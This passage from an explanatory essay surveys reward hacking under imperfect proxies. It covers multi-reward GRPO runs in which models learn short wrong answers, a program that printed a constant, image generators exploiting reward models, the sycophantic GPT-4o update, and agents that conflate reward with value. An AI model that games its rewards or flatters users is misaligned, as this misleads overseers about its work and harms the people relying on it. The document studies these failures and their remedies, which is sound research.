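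So theory does not show that stronger optimisation of an imperfect proxy must end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which does not play down the risks, also says that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. Still, there is more reason to worry about omitted attributes than about spikes. A spike requires a special kind of mistake, whereas Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that leaves something out and rises with what remains, and most designers know of something they have left out. But as Neth stresses, the theorem describes the end of optimisation, not how soon a system gets there. A recommender that stops at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ has done only good. Cross and colleagues take this as a reason to limit optimisation, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of actions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that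 changing the proxy along the way can also avoid the loss.

### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns can cause the loss or prevent it, depending on where they occur. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns in the true objective cause it. They assume that each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and that utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, along with other technical requirements. The hundredth unit of revenue then does much less good than the first, but optimizing the proxy keeps increasing revenue at the expense of attributes whose next unit would do a lot of good.

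Diminishing returns in the proxy have the opposite effect. In the restaurant example with the straight limit, suppose the designers mistakenly give satisfaction half the weight of meals. Owners would choose 5 each of meals and satisfaction, worth 4.47. The table compares three proxies with this mistake.

| Proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m + 0.5q$ | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 29% |
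| $\sqrt{m} + 0.5\sqrt{q}$ | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 5% |
| $\log m + 0.5\log q$ | 6.7 | 3.3 | 4.41 | 1% |

With the plain sum, each meal always adds more reward than the lost satisfaction removes, so the agent never stops. With the square root or the logarithm, the reward for a little more satisfaction grows without limit as satisfaction approaches zero and eventually exceeds the reward for another meal, so the agent never sacrifices satisfaction completely. Returns that diminish only mildly may not prevent a complete sacrifice, and a very small weight can still leave satisfaction close to zero. With a weight of 0.1, the square-root proxy produces a satisfaction of only 0.1.

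None of this helps an attribute that the proxy leaves out. Suppose kitchen hygiene also takes money and nobody rewards it. The agent will spend the money on meals, because hygiene is worth nothing to it and another unit of $\log m$ is worth something, though possibly very little. Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that keeps rising, however slowly.

The incentive disappears only if the proxy stops rising altogether. Suppose the recommender's designers cap its reward, so that revenue and engagement quality together earn at most 10 points. The system can reach the cap at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, where true utility is at its maximum of 20, and gains nothing by taking more from diversity or well-being. It also gains nothing by protecting them, since $(5, 5, 0, 0)$ earns the same 10 points with half the true utility. If the designers set the cap at 14 instead, the system can continue to $(7, 7, 1, 1)$, where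 true utility is back to its starting value of 16.

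## How adding up several sound metrics can harm the most important one

In the restaurant example, the agent sacrificed customer satisfaction because its designers gave satisfaction too little weight. But giving it equal weight would not guarantee its protection. Li and colleagues rewarded a language model equally for being correct and for staying under 200 tokens, and it learned to write very short wrong answers. Both metrics were sound, since a checker compared each final answer with the true one and short correct solutions existed, so the harm came from the rule for combining them.

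### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on rewards. Like the training of the maths tutor in the first section, it compares several answers to the same prompt, typically eight. The aggregation rule gives each answer a single reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

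In symbols, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If a correct answer earned only 0.1, the average and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the advantages would not change at all.

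### Why training favours the easier channel

Li and colleagues analyse a single prompt with two reward channels, each worth 0 or 1. Correctness is the primary channel, the one the owners care about most, and brevity is the auxiliary one. The policy has three options. Giving up earns nothing. A short guess always earns the brevity point and is correct with probability $\eta$. A worked solution is both short and correct with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it gets no brevity point and is correct with probability $\rho$. The paper calls $\eta$ the compatibility of the two channels and $\rho$ the primary success rate.

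With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the probabilities are as follows.

| Option | Both points | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Worked solution | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The worked solution is correct 91% of the time and the guess only 10%, but the guess earns more because it always gets the brevity point. The difference in total reward is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, which is 0.09 here. It disappears only if every answer satisfies both channels or the worked solution never fails. For owners who weight correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the worked solution is worth 0.83 and the guess 0.19.

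The paper's main theorem covers any symmetric aggregation rule (one that gives the same result if the two channels swap scores) that rewards one satisfied channel more than none. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the average GRPO update eventually drives the probability of the short guess to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. An answer that satisfies both channels gets the same reward whether it is a guess or a worked solution. Otherwise, the guess always satisfies one channel, while the worked solution may satisfy neither, so the guess has the higher average advantage in any mix of answers.

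The true reward can rise early in training before it falls. Li and colleagues simulated a policy that starts by giving up half the time, writing a worked solution 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Worked solutions became more common at first, because they earn more than giving up, and the true reward rose. Guessing then increased to 99% after about 10,000 updates, and the true reward fell. The theorem describes where training ends, not how fast it gets there. From one starting point, with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the same shift to guessing took a million updates, far more than a normal training run. Hard problems have a low $\rho$, which widens the gap.

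### Why a smaller weight may not help

Whether the takeover is a failure depends on what the owners value. If they value correctness at $w_P$ and brevity at $w_A$, they are better off with worked solutions only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. For owners who value the two equally, the takeover is not a failure. For owners who are better off with worked solutions, giving brevity a smaller weight would fix the problem if the algorithm followed the expected reward exactly. Brevity's weight would need to be below $\rho$ times the weight of correctness.

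This repair fails under GRPO when no answer in a group is correct, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and the small weight cancels out. Suppose brevity has a weight of 0.1, and the model writes eight answers to a hard problem. None is correct and two are short. The two short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so the short ones have an advantage of 1.73, the same as the two correct answers had in the earlier example.

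Li and colleagues computed the largest safe weight for channels that never coincide ($\eta = 0$). When $\rho = 0.7$, brevity can have up to 88% of the weight of correctness. When $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 52% or 29%, depending on where the policy starts. When $\rho = 0.2$, even 0.1% is too much. A set of training problems usually includes some very hard ones, so no single weight is safe for all of them. In the theory, each prompt has its own policy, so a habit of guessing on hard prompts would do no damage elsewhere. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the habit can spread to other prompts.

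The experiments broadly support this. With brevity at a tenth of the total weight, Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters both ended up giving very short answers with poor accuracy. Li and colleagues also tried a deliberately pointless second reward, which gave a point for any negative final answer. On the smaller model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to nearly 100% negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this. On the larger model, a weight of 0.1 was harmless. An owner who tuned the weight on one model could therefore find that it does harm on another.

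### Different answers with the same total

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a loss of information. They trained language models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, length and format (the reasoning and the answer each had to be inside the correct tags). Each answer therefore gets three scores, but training uses only their sum.

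| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tags, too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, no tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong but tidy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct and tidy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If four answers in a group are correct without tags and four are wrong but tidy, all eight have a total of 2, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which answers were right. If the four correct answers are also too long, they get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones get +1, so training makes the correct answers less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) also shows mathematically that a correct answer can have a negative advantage when other rewards are added.

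In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 between training steps 35 and 40, while the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The run would have appeared to be going very well to anyone watching only the total reward.

The length limit left enough room for reasoning. Answers of up to 2,800 tokens received the full length reward, which fell to zero at 3,000, where the answer was cut off. A correct, correctly formatted solution of 2,000 tokens would have earned all three points. But a model that reaches the cutoff on a hard problem never closes its tags, so it loses both the format and length points. Short answers avoid this, and the model can learn to write them much faster than it can learn mathematics.

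Once short wrong answers dominate, recovery is difficult because the model rarely writes the full solutions that training would need to reinforce. A run by Li and colleagues is good evidence of this. Its brevity bonus shrank automatically once more than half the answers were short, and reached zero within about twenty steps. The model then trained on correctness alone, but still finished with answers of about nine tokens.

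Training with equal weights lowered the average accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model on three sets of competition problems from 55.9% to 37.5%. On the hardest set, AIME, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. But a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights. Qwen3-4B reached 54.3%, about where it started, when trained with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers in groups. It reached 52.5% with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each channel before adding them. Most of these figures come from single runs, but differences this large suggest that the algorithm matters as well as the aggregation rule. Standardising each channel doesn't reliably prevent the drop, since accuracy also collapsed when Li and colleagues tried a similar method.

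### Paying for the secondary metric only when the primary one is met

Li and colleagues' remedy is to pay for brevity only if the answer is correct. With primary reward $R_P$, auxiliary reward $R_A$ and a positive constant $\lambda$, the combined reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. In the earlier example, the short guess now has an expected reward of 0.10, and the worked solution has 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that under this rule the average GRPO update leads to the worked solution from any starting point if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

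The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt out of four.

| Reward | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Short answers | Short and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 20% | 12% |
| Sum of both | 0.220 | 9 | 100% | 21% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 71% | 33% |

With the gate, 29% of answers miss the brevity target, which answers trained on the summed reward always met. Answers are also correct less often than with training on correctness alone. But the gate produces the most answers that are both short and correct, which is presumably the goal of adding a brevity reward. A stricter rule that gives a reward only when an answer meets both targets did no better than the sum, with a pass@4 of 0.219. Under that rule a correct long answer gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce worked solutions that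 the model can't yet shorten.

The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers, but 39% of the smaller model's answers were still short and wrong after gated training. Some of the comparisons are also closer than the table suggests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain sum kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 because the model learned to fit its reasoning into the 128-token limit. The gated reward reached 0.627, and correctness alone reached 0.766. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a much higher token limit, accuracy ended at 0.579 with the plain sum, 0.663 with the gated reward and 0.708 with correctness alone.

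The gate did best in programming, where the auxiliary reward was for fast code. Summing the rewards cut Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, because the model wrote fast programs that were wrong. The gated model scored 0.595, and its programs were about 11% faster than those of the model trained only on correctness. On one problem, the smaller Qwen3 model trained on the sum wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input. The gated version solved the problem with a single pass through the data, while the version trained only on correctness used a slow nested loop.

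Gating can still cause problems on prompts that are easy for the model. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together. Each task had a length reward that counted in full only if the answer passed the task's main test, and writing also had a gated quality score from a reward model. The run with gated rewards scored 7.9 points lower on mathematics and 5.3 points higher on writing than a run without any of them.

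Part of the harm comes from groups in which every answer is correct, which make up about 16% of the mathematics groups late in training. The answers in these groups differ only in their length scores, and standardisation magnifies tiny differences. Suppose seven of eight correct answers have the same length score and the eighth scores 0.01 less. Under Leng and colleagues' algorithm, the eighth answer's combined score is −2.47, while a wrong answer in a group with four perfect answers and four wrong ones gets only −1.87. Training therefore pushes the model away from a slightly long correct answer more strongly than from a wrong one.

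Leng and colleagues fix this by adjusting the auxiliary scores within each group so that an answer with a higher primary score never has a lower auxiliary score, and all answers with a perfect primary score get the same auxiliary score. On average over the four tasks, this did better than keeping or dropping the gated rewards. However, a model no longer gets extra reward for writing the shorter of two correct solutions to the same problem.

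Dropping the secondary rewards also causes problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a search agent that exploited a reward with five components. Verma made the reward conditional on correctness but kept several components. Runs that rewarded only the accuracy of the answer collapsed, while runs with several rewards did not, and without rewards for behaviour the agent made far too many tool calls.

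### Raising the weight of lagging metrics

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change the weights during training. For each metric, their method tracks the average score, how much the score varies and whether it has recently improved. A metric gets more weight if it is behind the others, unstable or stuck. If metric $i$ has an average score $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and a recent change $\Delta_i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all $K$ metrics, its weight is

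$$w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}, \qquad U_i = \operatorname{softplus}\!\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\operatorname{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i).$$

Here $\lambda$, $k_s$ and $k_p$ are constants that set the strength of each signal (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the gate). Softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, is a smooth function close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones.

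At step 40 of the failed run, accuracy was 0.09, and format and length averaged about 0.94 each. With $k_s = 5$, the shortfall term alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each. A correct answer that scored on neither format nor length would then earn 2.6, while a wrong answer that scored on both would earn 0.4. In practice the method adjusts the weights from the start, so training should never reach this state.

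Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights, and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights. But the secondary scores were lower with adaptive weights than with equal weights, at 70.2 instead of 94.4 for format and 69.3 instead of 94.2 for length. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that need long reasoning, which sometimes hits the length limit. The method has several constants to set, and accuracy ranged from 60.7% down to 54.5% over the values they tried, which is slightly below the untrained model.

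Adaptive weights can improve one metric without harming another. In another experiment, models answered questions from retrieved documents and earned rewards for correctness and good citations. With equal weights, one model cited a document that named the right person, Rob Davies, but then described a government department instead of answering the question. Adaptive weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. They made little difference when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. In that case, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 78.9 to 79.5.

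### Deciding which metric is primary

Gating requires somebody to choose the primary metric. This is usually easy, because people who train a model on mathematics know they want right answers. Li and colleagues also offer an automatic method. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choose the reward that changed the model least. They reason that a reward that can be earned with a simple trick pulls the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering every question with the same negative number. The method chose correctness in every experiment, and the auxiliary rewards changed the model between 2.8 and 23 times as much as correctness did.

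However, this measures how ordinary the rewarded behaviour is, not how much it matters. Suppose the owners of a tutoring assistant reward it for greeting pupils politely, which it nearly always does already. Training on greetings alone would hardly change it, so the procedure would probably choose politeness as the primary metric. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. They also leave open what to do when several metrics deserve priority or none does. None does for the hypothetical tutor from the first section, because exercises solved, pupil ratings and brevity are all stand-ins for later skill. Gating the other two on solved exercises would still reward a tutor that gives away the answers.

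Adaptive weighting gives more weight to the lagging metric, without anyone having to name a primary one. That works in mathematics because accuracy is both the most important metric and the hardest to improve. But a hard, unimportant requirement, such as answering in rhyme, would also attract weight. Owners can add a fixed preference to the method, but when Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the preference of each other metric, average accuracy was 60.2%, about the same as without the preference. The same two-to-one ratio used as fixed weights produced an average accuracy of only 45.9%.

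To judge the result, we have to decide which metric matters most, even if the method works without that decision. The plain average of accuracy, format and length, which training was maximising, is higher with equal weights (75.4) than with adaptive weights (66.8). Adaptive weighting counts as an improvement only because accuracy matters more than the other two metrics. A mathematics model that is usually wrong is not much use, even if its answers are tidy.

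### Why more rewards delay hacking in image generators

Researchers have added rewards to prevent hacking in image generation, with partial success. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained text-to-image models on rewards including GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt. Models trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but often left out or simplified the background. Adding HPS, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images, kept the objects right and made the scenes richer.

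The extra reward made hacking milder and later but did not end it. The shortcuts could still dominate after enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point slowed the rise in reward, but the pictures had similar faults once the reward reached the same level. The evidence here is mostly visual comparison, and Liang and colleagues did not measure how long the delay lasts. In one model, the GenEval score after 300 rounds of training was also lower when the model trained on three rewards together (0.924) than when GenEval was the only reward (0.976).

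Adding HPS as a second reward helped because it covers the background, which GenEval does not measure. In the language model results, adding a reward for brevity did harm because the correctness check in mathematics already covered the main goal, and brevity only added an easier way to earn points.

The quality of the added reward matters too. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested how often various reward models agreed with people about which of two images was better. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its text, agreed 60% of the time, and the best reward model agreed 88%. When they trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while two measures of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%, almost entirely after step 200.

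Ba and colleagues also find that combined rewards suppress hacking only partly. They blame the use of one target for every prompt, since the highest score a good image can reach varies by prompt. Pushing every image towards the same high score rewards shortcuts on prompts where a good image can't score that well. Their method instead aims for the best combinations of scores found for each prompt, and removes weak reward models once they start to cause visible damage. Human judges preferred its images nearly 80% of the time. The idea may not carry over to text. When Li and colleagues adapted a simplified version for mathematics, the model again learned to give nine-token answers.

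An average can also hide damage, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that improve on every metric. With their method, 48% of images improved on both metrics when two were considered, but only 17% improved on all four.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released an update over 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

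OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It often tests small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in one model. The sycophantic update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

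In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward based on them probably made the shift larger. Individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In a made-up example, a candid reply beats a flattering one by 0.30 on the existing rewards, and each of three changes favours the flattering reply by 0.12. The candid reply still leads by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, which testing the changes one at a time would never reveal.

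OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the new model. These tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests were likely to share its bias towards agreeable answers.

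The clearest warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. The company chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

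The case resembles Li and colleagues' experiments in that an extra reward shifted behaviour away from what the primary reward had protected. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI has not published the weights or any experiment that separates the effects of the changes, and it offers its explanation as an early assessment. Thumbs-up ratings are also a more flawed metric than a token count, because people sometimes reward answers that are bad for them.

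OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly blamed the timing of the feedback. It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which a rating given just after a reply cannot measure.

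## Long-term value that the system cannot observe

A system cannot learn from a long-term outcome that goes unobserved, which can happen in four ways. The outcome may arrive late, be known for only some users, go unrecorded, or depend on a comparison with something that never happened. Each problem needs a different fix. All four apply to the hypothetical tutor from the first section, whose owners care what a pupil can do unaided a year later.

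### Late, partial, unrecorded and counterfactual outcomes

The simplest problem is delay. Even if every pupil sits a test after a year and the owners record every score, the results arrive long after the tutor has finished training. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 students an hour of AI tutoring, an hour of human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and tested them straight afterwards. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. They did not check whether the gains lasted for months, partly because AI improves so quickly that the tutors could be out of date before the results came out. Late results can still show whether the old tutor worked and help to train its successor.

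Outcomes can also be visible for some pupils and missing for others. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomised trial of Medly, an AI science tutor, in English secondary schools. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last one. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the tutored group lost 27.7%. Adjusted for the first test, tutored pupils averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and control pupils 11.39. If the missing tutored pupils resembled those who stayed, the missing control pupils would have to average about 19 marks to close this gap, which seems unlikely. Over a whole year the losses would probably be larger. If owners train a tutor only on the scores of pupils who stay, they also reward it for driving the weakest ones away, because that raises the average.

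Waiting doesn't help with an outcome that nobody records, such as whether the pupil still chooses to do maths. A platform may also record something that merely looks like the outcome. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. On supervised questions that checked what students had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, also relative to graph problems. Without supervision, the same relative odds rose by 85%. Owners with only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more. The 25% figure is imprecise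 (the 95% interval runs from 2% to 44%), but a fall with supervision and a rise without it are hard to explain without chatbots.

The tutor's benefit to a pupil is the difference between the pupil's score with the tutor and the score the same pupil would have had without it. Even perfect records contain only one of these scores, because the pupil either had the tutor or did not. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that text logs may not even reveal whether an action helps or harms.

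A tutoring example illustrates the proof. In spoken lessons, half the pupils sound unsure, and the tutor gives a hint to exactly those pupils. The logs record the words but not the tone of voice, and every pupil passes. The unsure pupils may have needed the hint to pass, while the others would have passed either way. In that case, giving everyone a hint produces a pass rate of 100%, and giving nobody a hint produces 50%. It may instead be that the unsure pupils would have passed anyway, and that a hint would have made the confident ones stop thinking and fail. Then giving everyone a hint produces 50%, and giving nobody a hint produces 100%. The logs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. Assigning hints at random would reveal the average effect, but not the effect on any one pupil.

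### Why a late outcome teaches little

Suppose the owners are willing to wait a year for each result. The result may still have little influence on training, and one reason is discounting. With a daily discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a year away keeps only

$$0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$$

of its weight. If an easy lesson earns 1 point today and a demanding one earns 10 points in a year, the demanding lesson counts for 0.26 and the easy one wins. Keeping half the weight after a year takes a factor of about 0.998, and the demanding lesson then counts for about 5.

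Owners could choose a higher discount factor or stop discounting, but neither helps if the training run ends before the outcome arrives. Longer runs also bring more noise. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of an outcome grows with time, because more chance events and later choices affect it.

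Once the outcome arrives, the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. Sometimes an early action helps only if the right actions follow, as when an agent picks up a key and much later has to open a door with it. In other cases nothing that happens in between affects the outcome, and the algorithm has to ignore all of it. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most methods assume that more recent actions are more responsible for the outcome. Such methods would tend to credit the tutor's last revision session for a result that came from a good explanation of fractions in October.

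Many actions could be responsible for a long-term outcome. Zhang reports that a language model solves a simple school problem in 200 to 800 tokens, while an agent working on a software task takes 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Methods such as GRPO give every token in a run the same credit, so in a failed run a wrong decision on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of good ones after it. A year of tutoring is about as long as a software task, since 100 sessions with 20 replies of 150 tokens each come to 300,000 tokens. Unlike a software task, however, the year can't be repeated with the same pupil.

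Each session also has a tiny effect compared with everything else that moves a test score, such as a new teacher, private lessons or an illness. Random assignment keeps these outside causes from biasing the comparison, but they still add noise. To detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations at twice its standard error, owners need about $8/d^2$ pupils in each of two groups. Harrison and colleagues found an effect of 0.33 for four weeks of tutoring, which takes about 73 pupils per group to detect. If a year of tutoring had the same total effect, spread evenly over 100 sessions, detecting one session's contribution would take about 735,000 pupils per group.

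By the time such results are in, the owners will probably have replaced the tutor. Harrison and colleagues call the wait "evaluation lag" and the changes to the system in the meantime "intervention drift". The results keep some value because teaching functions such as adaptive practice and feedback change more slowly than models and interfaces. A finding that pupils learn more when they attempt a problem before getting help might still hold after several changes of model, though a finding about how one model phrases its hints probably won't.

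### Confusing reward with value

When a late outcome can't serve as the reward, owners are tempted to reward the situations that lead to it. This confuses reward with value. A situation's reward is how good it is in itself now, and its value is how much good is likely to follow from it. For most pupils, revising for an exam has a low reward but a high value.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong in a model with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1 and the terminal goal has a large reward $M$. In tutoring, these states could be ordinary weeks, tedious revision and passing an exam. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. At the instrumental goal, it can stay indefinitely or move straight to the terminal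 goal, which always leads back to the common state.

Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$. The best policy always moves on. On average, 15 of every 17 steps are in the common state and one is in each of the others, so the average reward is $(20 - 1)/17 \approx 1.12$. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward $r$ with value $V$ if, apart from a change of scale or a constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

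where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. The table measures value relative to the common state.

| State | Reward | Value | Proxy with $\beta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

An agent that keeps moving on earns an average of about 1.3 on this proxy, and an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1.7. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to revise forever and never sit the exam, which earns a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. This policy becomes the best one for the proxy once $\beta$ passes about 0.13. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, a $\beta$ of about 0.011 is enough. The paper's main theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ lead to this worst outcome.

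Ordinary human feedback can cause a system to conflate reward with long-term value. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. The usual algorithm treats their choices as comparisons of only the rewards within the clips, so it counts the promise of the final position as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, the reward learned from enough comparisons equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

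In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. One agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward was high there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns a proxy reward for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, which is a normal early step in treatment. The therapist can keep earning this reward by never building up to longer periods, whereas the reward stops if the patient is cured and leaves.

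The theorem covers only the three-state example, and its authors expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. But they name two warning signs: a very good state that the agent can't visit often, and a promising but unpleasant state that it can revisit easily. The hypothetical tutor has both, since a pupil passes an exam once but can revise every day.

Rewarding promise is safe if only changes in promise are rewarded, a technique called potential-based shaping. In the example, moving from the common state to the instrumental goal would add 16.8 to the reward, going on to the terminal goal would add 2.1, and returning to the common state would subtract 18.9. A full loop adds up to zero and staying put adds nothing, so these rewards don't change which policy is best. They can speed up learning, but the system still needs a source for the true reward.

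### The argument about well-being

An exam at least produces a mark. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, consider advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the long-run outcome is the user's well-being. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Their argument has four premises:

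1. In these conversations, what users want to hear often differs from what serves them in the long run.
2. Well-being arrives late and is hard to observe at scale.
3. Training therefore relies on dense signals, which are available all the time, such as engagement, helpfulness and emotional resonance.
4. Optimising these signals produces appealing conversations that don't serve users' long-run well-being.

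Users seem to approve of some conversations that do not serve their long-term interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. The study classified risks and did not follow users to see whether harm occurred. There is also evidence that approval and benefit can occur together. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied a topic and wrote an essay. Those students enjoyed learning more, scored higher on a test without AI, and kept part of the gain a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

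Effects on well-being appear late, but researchers can observe them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people stop using AI assistants, surveyed them daily and followed up two weeks after the final survey. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being AI on students over a semester. Loneliness fell in both the AI group and the control group, but faster with the AI. Without a control group, the study would have credited the AI with the whole decline.

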